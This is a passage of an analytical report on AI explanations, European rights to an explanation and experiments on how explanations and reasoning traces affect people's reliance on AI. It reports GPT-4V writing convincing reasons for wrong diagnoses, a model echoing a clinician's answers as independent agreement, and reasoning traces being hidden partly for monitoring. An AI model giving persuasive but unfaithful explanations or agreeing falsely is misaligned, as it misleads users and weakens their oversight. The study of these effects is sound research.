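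Participants in a study like this learn each system's accuracy from the researchers and have no reason to doubt it, whereas a hospital patient has to decide whether to believe the accuracy figure. One argument for interpretability is that it could expose a misleading figure, as the readable rules did in the pneumonia project. The study is therefore better evidence of what people prefer when they know a system's accuracy than of what they would want when they do not.

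The choices were also hypothetical. The paper appeared shortly before ChatGPT, so most participants had probably never used a chatbot that could explain itself in fluent prose. People who are now used to such explanations might value them more, or might have learned to discount them.

### What European law requires

Laws record what institutions demand from AI systems, which can differ from what users want. The European Union has two laws that give people a claim to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If a computer made a significant decision about them without human involvement, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

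In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment indicated that she could not afford it, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked. The court ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result.

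The court said that handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. A complete account of a neural network's computation would probably fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month. The lender can find this by changing the income figure and running the system again, without looking inside it.

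The explanation must still be true, because a convincing but invented reason would not describe the principles the company actually applied. The court asks for an explanation that is faithful to how the decision depended on the person's data, but not for one that describes the internal states of a network. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which examines the system on the person's behalf and decides how much the person may see.

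The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 13 protects the organisation that uses such a system by requiring developers to make the system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret its output and use it properly. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Much of this information is about how well the system performs, but developers must also describe any features it has for explaining its output.

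Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask the organisation for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played in it. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if a human made the final decision. A bank could comply by telling an applicant that their credit score counted heavily against them and that a member of staff confirmed the refusal, without explaining which features in a network produced the score.

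Developers originally had to comply with Article 13 from August 2026 in most cases. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether people can use Article 86, which is in a different chapter, before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

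None of the three articles requires an account of a network's internals, so European lawmakers evidently did not think institutions had to provide one before using AI in important decisions. But these rights should not be treated mainly as evidence about trust. The Court of Justice tied the right in Article 15 to people's ability to contest automated decisions, and Vredenburgh gives the same purpose for explanations. The law can work as intended even if an applicant who learns why a lender refused her trusts its system less, as she may.

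One aim of the AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, but lawmakers assumed without testing that transparency would help. EU rights to an explanation also do not cover most everyday use of chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash cannot use Article 15 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act to find out why it gave its answer, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

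## Experiments on explanations and people's reliance on AI

Researchers can test how explanations affect the people who read them. In a typical experiment, some people get an AI's answer alone and others get the same answer with an explanation. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. By comparing these counts, they can tell whether explanations help people judge the AI's answers or only make them more likely to agree.

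Most of the explanations in these experiments give reasons why an answer is right, or describe roughly which facts contributed to it. Very few describe what a network computed. So the experiments are good evidence about how explanations affect users, but weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

### Experiments before chatbots

In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close to testing Rudin's advice on ordinary people. They showed participants models that made identical predictions, but let only some participants see how the model combined its inputs. Those who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, as Rudin would expect. But participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. Ding and colleagues list the experiment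 among several that found no significant effect of explanations on trust.

The finding casts some doubt on the idea that people who understand a model will know when to doubt it. Someone might know that a pricing formula adds a fixed sum for each bathroom and still accept an absurd price for a flat whose listing has a typing error, because the arithmetic is correct. To catch the mistake, they would have to think about the flat itself.

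Also in 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied people who made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), the team of person and AI did no better. The invented user in the first section behaved similarly, accepting more recommendations while discrimination stayed at 20 points.

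### Chatbot answers with explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so an experimenter has to remove the explanation to measure its effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants were not told during the experiment whether an answer was right.

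The researchers chose difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people who tried each question got it right. The table gives the share of Theta's answers that participants adopted. The last two columns are calculated from the others. They show how often participants would answer correctly if Theta were right half the time, as it was, or 90% of the time, assuming people still accepted its answers at the same rates.

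| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct with a 50% accurate AI | Correct with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% | 74.2% |

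When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, participants were more likely to accept it if it was wrong than if it was right, probably because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer sounds more likely. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the results don't establish that explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

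Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it came without an explanation and 27.6% of the time if it came with one. Explanations also made them more confident in their own final answers, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between these effects was significant. The links were real and relevant, and usually led to accurate information, so people who followed one had a good chance of finding out when Theta was wrong. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta because it conflicted with its sources.

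But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked on all four occasions when they had links. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who did not. People who clicked also took longer, about 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1.

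Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even when the links were random, and that one citation raised it as much as five. People who checked a citation reported lower trust in the answer. The researchers had expected this because they treat checking as a sign of distrust, but it would also be expected if people opened irrelevant links and were disappointed. The experiment measured only trust, so it could not show whether citations made anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Together with Kim's results, it suggests that sources help people who read them and reassure people who don't.

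Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

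Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, particularly when it listed steps or cited sources. Several who knew a lot about language models rejected this. One said that ChatGPT had been trained to write answers that look like explanations because people find those useful. A plausible explanation may be especially misleading to everyone else, because it seems to reveal the system's reasoning as well as support its answer.

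### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

Studies of doctors often report more positive results. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions reported a positive effect, and trust rose in 24 of 33 studies. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, compared with similar AI support without explanations.

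These counts are less reassuring than they look, because decisions improve whenever doctors accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. Only six studies in the review measured safety. Two had positive results, two had negative results and two fell in between.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people as well as doctors, and separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI. The figures here come from the earlier preprint.

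The 623 lay participants looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph once with the AI's help and once without. An image classifier trained only for this task made the predictions, and the researchers chose the photographs so that every participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Each participant got one of four kinds of help. One was the prediction with the classifier's confidence. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

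| Help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Every kind of help moved people towards the AI's answer, and the written explanation moved them furthest. That explanation gave the best overall result only because the AI was right 10 times out of 12. If these shifts stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would beat the bare prediction only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, and below about 61% people would do better without AI.

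Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of help. When the prediction was wrong, adding a written explanation did more harm than showing the prediction alone, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.035), so its size is uncertain.

The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a warning sign of melanoma and was partly true of this mole. The researchers found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but picked ambiguous ones and matched them to the diagnosis. A dermatologist could have weighed these signs against the rest of the photograph, but a lay reader could hardly do so.

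Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from GPT-4V's poor explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs, so putting the reasons in sentences seems to have mattered more than their quality.

The second part of the study tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. They saw photographs of more than 30 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and its mistakes had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

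Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians use their expertise to resist bad advice. That is plausible, but physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose by following wrong suggestions. They also often didn't follow correct ones. The AI was right in about four out of five cases, but with its help the physicians' first choice was correct in only about a third. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

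A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives the expertise account some support. The researchers called someone deferential if they were right about some cases where the AI was right and about none where it was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential people was about seven percentage points higher among the students. This measure is rough, because someone who never knows the answer and only occasionally copies the AI would also count as deferential.

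Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, they gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

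### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment on radiologists had a more hopeful main result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Each case consisted of a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for either a diagnosis, five possible diagnoses with explanations, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

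Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. They were also right 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

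Their own results give little support to that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step output 30.4% of the time and the plain output 30.6% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that the step-by-step version was more often right. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it explained step by step, against 75% when it did not. That difference is one case in 20, too small to be significant in itself, but every radiologist in a group saw the same outputs, so the extra right answer reached the whole group. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning brought no significant advantage. They point out that this removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether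 GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the others (p = 0.016 against the plain output).

So the reasoning may have helped the radiologists a little beyond improving the answer, but the study cannot show how much. The comparison is also imperfect because the plain output sometimes included a brief reason for the diagnosis and was shorter, averaging 63 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step version.

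The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the suggestion and the reasons were wrong. Doctors are taught to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, but giving them a list may have the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that five options look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others. One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years and more masses in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. The step-by-step output reached that diagnosis, but the list of five did not include melanoma.

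### Why the two medical studies differ

Lay people lost 21.1 points of accuracy when a written explanation supported a wrong answer, whereas radiologists seem to have benefited from step-by-step reasoning. Part of the difference is expertise, since the radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and were working in their own field. The skin study's lead author, quoted by Zewe, thinks that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's reasons against it, while lay people use those reasons to form an opinion.

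The tasks also gave people different things to check. The radiologists could check whether a step such as "the patient was blind for several years" matched a written case history, which averaged 55 words. The lay participants had a photograph and a claim that a mole's border was irregular, and they had to judge the irregularity without knowing how irregular a harmless mole's border can be.

The two studies also generated their explanations differently. In the radiology study, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, so the reasoning could change the answer. In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote its explanation after the classifier had made its prediction, so the explanation could not correct a mistake. Even reasoning written before the answer may not faithfully explain it. Experiments that show people the full reasoning trace of a current model raise further problems.

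The timing of the advice may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues did not vary it, but Xu and colleagues did, and found that the share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before judging for themselves. Xu and colleagues also claim in the preprint's abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but in their results, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people or physicians.

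### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance can be a reasonable way to save effort, because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard enough that the explanation made checking much easier. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve the decisions people make with AI only if they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not.

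By this standard, a line drawn through a maze is a nearly perfect explanation, because anyone can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the AI found the path. A list of the inputs that most influenced a loan decision is much less useful, because it can be entirely accurate and still not help the reader judge whether the decision was right.

Suppose a person thinks an answer has probability *q* of being wrong, a wrong answer would waste *L* minutes, and checking takes *c* minutes and always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile if *c* is less than *qL*. If a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes and the person thinks there is a 10% chance of one, the expected loss is three minutes. The theory therefore predicts that they will not spend five minutes checking, but will check if an explanation cuts the time to two minutes.

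An explanation can also change *q*, the person's estimate of the chance of an error. If a fluent explanation lowers *q* to 5%, the expected loss falls to 1.5 minutes, and even a two-minute check no longer looks worthwhile. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier while making people less likely to check. When it lowers *q* without giving any real evidence that the answer is right, it works as persuasion.

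This fits much of what the experiments found. Sources make checking easier for people willing to click on them, and a careful reader can spot a contradiction in the text without extra work. Lay people looking at moles could not have checked the explanation however hard they tried, so it could only persuade them.

The theory also suggests that the experiments may exaggerate how rarely people check. Participants in Kim's study received $3.75 regardless of how well they answered, so *L* was close to zero and, unsurprisingly, most never opened a link. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole has far more to lose. However, the theory assumes that people weigh trade-offs sensibly, and a patient may avoid checking for fear of bad news.

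Explanations can persuade people without being false. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could use a dashboard that showed, for instance, which facts had most influenced the AI's prediction and what change to the applicant's profile would reverse it. Others could get the same kinds of information in conversation. These explanations came from analysing the model's predictions and were not just arguments for its answer, but people with either interface relied on the AI too much. Overreliance was worse when language models ran the conversation.

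Gaole He and colleagues blame an "illusion of explanatory depth", which is the feeling that you understand something in more detail than you do. A person who has asked an AI several questions about its decision and received sensible replies may feel that they have examined the decision. But they may have learned only what the model did, when they needed to know whether the applicant would repay the loan.

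### Committing to an answer first

If people accept AI advice because thinking takes effort, a designer can require them to do some thinking. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One asked people to make their own decision before they could see the AI's. A paper by He and colleagues cites the work as evidence that these designs reduce overreliance. But participants liked them less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most, so a company that sells a chatbot has little reason to choose them.

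In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors do worse when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's and point out disagreements. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who had to answer first scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points.

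Committing to an answer before seeing the AI did not improve clinicians' scores, and it may have lowered them on the decisions that matter most to patients. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored about as well as any of the clinicians who used it, so clinicians in this trial were likely to do better the more of its advice they took. Spitzer and colleagues mention similar earlier research, in which diagnostic software helped doctors who saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis but did little for those who saw them afterwards. When the AI is usually better than the person, a remedy for overreliance is less useful and can lead people to reject advice they should have taken.

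Clinicians also took longer when they committed to an answer first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about 46 minutes over 30 patients.

The least expected problem was that the clinician's answers influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases, half from each group, to see how far the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses overlapped with the clinician's first three. When the AI went first, its list included all three in 3% of cases. When the clinician went first, and the AI could see the clinician's answers, it included all three in 48%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would therefore have been relying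 partly on their own answers repeated back to them. Developers could avoid this by having the model write its list before it sees the clinician's, and hiding that list until the clinician has committed to their own.

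## Experiments that show people a model's reasoning trace

Most of the explanations in those experiments justified an answer that already existed. A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so readers may assume the trace shows how the model reached it. Checking whether it does requires tests on models, but experiments on people can show whether seeing the trace helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

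### What chatbots show

Developers can show users the whole trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary. DeepSeek gives access to the full trace of its R1 model, which is why researchers often use R1 in experiments.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the trace for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works best if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to publish unpolished reasoning. In early 2025, Anthropic showed Claude's full trace. One of its reasons was trust, since people who can see the reasoning can check the answer more easily, but it warned that the trace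 might not be faithful. Palod and colleagues now list Anthropic among the companies that show summaries.

### Five versions of the same answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether showing the trace makes answers easier to check, which is Anthropic's reason for showing it. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

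The experiment had five groups of about 25 people. The first saw only R1's answer. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, in under 250 words. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different DeepSeek model, V3, wrote these arguments afterwards from only the question and the answer.

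The table shows how often each group accepted R1's answers. Discrimination is the difference between the first two columns. The last column gives the share of responses in which participants said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
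| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. They say that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

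Their figures for the trace don't fit this conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation (by 14.6 percentage points), and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the group who read both sides did. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 43.9% for the one-sided argument.

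In the statistics at the end of the paper, Palod and colleagues compare every group with the one that read both sides. The trace group judged answers about equally well (60.5% correct, against 60.4% for the two-sided group; p = 0.933), and the group with no explanation did worse (p = 0.032). They did not test the trace against no explanation, but because the trace and two-sided groups scored almost the same, the evidence that traces help is about as good as the evidence that two-sided arguments do.

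The evidence isn't very good in either case. The p-value of 0.032 is one of 15 that the researchers calculated, and a result like this can easily occur by chance among that many tests. Their simpler comparison of the same two groups gave a gap of 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. A similar rough calculation for the trace, which treats every judgement as independent, gives a gain in discrimination of about 15 points, with an interval from −4 to 34. The trace probably helped these participants a little, and may not have helped at all. The experiment doesn't support the claim that traces persuade people without informing them.

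Palod and colleagues also asked participants how well they knew each problem. People who said they could not solve it judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace, 56.7% with both sides and 46.7% with no explanation. People who said they knew the answer immediately did better without any explanation (80.0%) than with the trace (63.6%). These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so this is only weak evidence that a long trace is more useful to people who cannot solve the problem themselves.

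### Feeling that you understand

Participants were least likely to say that R1's trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (56.5%), although it was the only text in the experiment that R1 wrote while working out that answer. They were most likely to say this of the one-sided argument (83.0%), which V3 wrote without access to R1's reasoning. Any resemblance between that argument and R1's reasoning would arise only because there are few ways to solve an exam question. The trace's low rating is one of the study's firmer results, since the gap between the trace and the two-sided arguments is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

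The feeling of understanding was also a bad guide to whether the answer was right. The paper's percentages imply that when people said the trace had helped them, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Nearly all of the trace's benefit therefore came from the cases in which readers said it had not helped.

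Participants gave this rating after they had judged the answer, so some of them may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already spotted a mistake in it. Either way, a developer who edited traces until everyone found them helpful might remove the signs that made people doubt wrong answers. A summary could do the same. Discrimination in this experiment was lower with summaries than with full traces, 15 points against 21, but the groups are far too small to show that the difference is real.

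### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compare two-sided explanations to peer review, in which referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. The clearest evidence for two-sided explanations comes from testing them against one-sided arguments, because the same model wrote both. The odds that people accepted a wrong answer were 1.7 times higher with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.017).

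Compared with the trace, the two-sided arguments mainly made people less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. People accepted 57.3% of answers with the two-sided arguments and 64.5% with the trace, and were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Which format is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates and the AI were right 90% of the time, about 72% of judgements would be correct with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. If the AI were right 30% of the time, the figures would be about 55% and 57%.

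The arguments against an answer may also not be specific to that answer. In one example from the paper, R1 had correctly solved an integral. V3's argument against the answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. A model can write such a list about any answer, so part of the effect may come from a general warning to be careful. But a warning alone would probably also have made people reject more correct answers, and this group accepted more of them than the group with no explanation.

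If the effect is real, it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can help people judge answers without being faithful, since V3's explanations were not based on how R1 reached its answers.

### Noticing errors in the reasoning

A trace could also help by exposing a mistake. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to check six factual claims each, with an AI's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. They planted an error in half of the traces. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The faulty reasoning placed the city first in California, then on the Atlantic coast, and correctly concluded that it is not on the West Coast.

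Participants accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was faulty. The lower rate may not be an improvement. In the Miami example the answer was right in both cases, so rejecting it because of the faulty reasoning was a mistake, though it would be sensible to doubt the AI's next answer.

A single sentence about confidence had at least as much effect. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement such as "I am confident in my reasoning", 84% when it ended with an admission of doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither. The researchers added these sentences to sound and faulty reasoning alike, so they gave no evidence of its quality. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay, or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference.

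Many participants said they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps people calibrate their trust. They also write that faulty reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but every version in their experiment came with reasoning, so they could not have made that comparison.

In a larger experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Critical or Compliant?*) asked 800 people directly whether they could see an error in an AI's reasoning. Each person saw one case, made up of a picture, a short description of what someone was doing, and the AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or contained one kind of error: it skipped a necessary step, contradicted itself, or invented a detail that was not in the picture or the text.

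| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People are much better at spotting a stated error than at noticing that something is missing. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in six AI models, which caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of missing steps. Prompting a model to look for missing steps raised its success to 90%, but the model also wrongly flagged about half of the sound reasoning. So having a second AI check the trace for the user would not yet solve the problem.

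Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that the six models produced without planted errors, affecting roughly 56–68% of it. That figure needs some caution because another AI model did the judging, and leaving out a step that is too obvious to mention is not really a fault. But the finding matters for products that show summaries of reasoning, because summaries leave out steps by design and readers can't tell whether the model or the summary skipped a step.

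Park and colleagues argue that people trust an AI when they agree with its verdict, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). But errors did reduce trust among people who noticed them. Those people rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.12 for people who missed the errors and 3.23 for sound reasoning. The study can't show whether people missed errors because they agreed with the verdict or agreed because they missed the errors.

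A confident tone made people less likely to report an error (40.5%, against 47.0% for a neutral tone) but did not change their trust. Park and colleagues describe this as a loss of scrutiny. However, these rates seem to include responses to sound reasoning as well as to errors. They average 46%, close to the average for all four rows of the table (48%) and well below the average for the three kinds of error (58%). Some of the drop may therefore come from people reporting fewer errors in sound reasoning.

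### Plain steps and elaborate formats

The layout of a reasoning trace should affect how easily people find errors in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for the same problem, all generated by GPT-5. They included plain step-by-step reasoning, plan-and-solve (setting out a plan and then carrying it out) and least-to-most (splitting the problem into smaller questions). The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in every format, and planted one error in some of the texts.

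Fifty people, recruited in classes at the researchers' institution, looked for errors in the reasoning. They found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain reasoning and 57.1% in plan-and-solve. They also wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the error-free texts in the plain format, compared with 19.2% for plan-and-solve and 20.8% for least-to-most. But more of them chose plan-and-solve as their favourite format than chose plain reasoning.

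The headline finding that people prefer the formats that serve them worst is weaker than it sounds. The preference for plan-and-solve was only 13 people against 11. When asked eight more specific questions, such as which format made errors easiest to detect, participants gave plain reasoning the most votes in total, 91 against 87. They also said they would rely most on the plain format, so they placed the most trust in the format that served them best.

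The difference in finding errors is more convincing than the difference in false alarms. The percentages are consistent with about 21 of 22 errors found in the plain format and 12 of 21 in plan-and-solve, a big gap even for numbers this small. For false alarms, they are consistent with about two of 26 cases against five of 26, a difference that could easily be luck. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for either difference, and a planted error may have been easier to see in one text than in another.

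Least-to-most did almost as well as plain reasoning at 90.5%, which makes it hard to say that structure itself is the problem. But the two figures come from partly different problems, because the researchers planted errors in questions that combine facts from several documents for only two formats, which included least-to-most but not plain reasoning.

### Reading a trace and following it

The texts in these experiments were short. Lim's averaged fewer than four steps, and Sun's were a few sentences long. Real traces can be much longer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averaged over 15,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per mathematics question. That is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read.

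The previous section's reasoning about effort suggests that few people would do that unless a mistake would be very serious. According to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), raw R1 traces required more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries, explanations written afterwards or traces that a program had verified as correct. Felder and colleagues turned traces into interactive diagrams to make them easier to read. In a test with 18 people, readers of the diagrams understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than readers of the raw text. But a second language model sorts and summarises the trace to make the diagram, so readers have to trust that model too.

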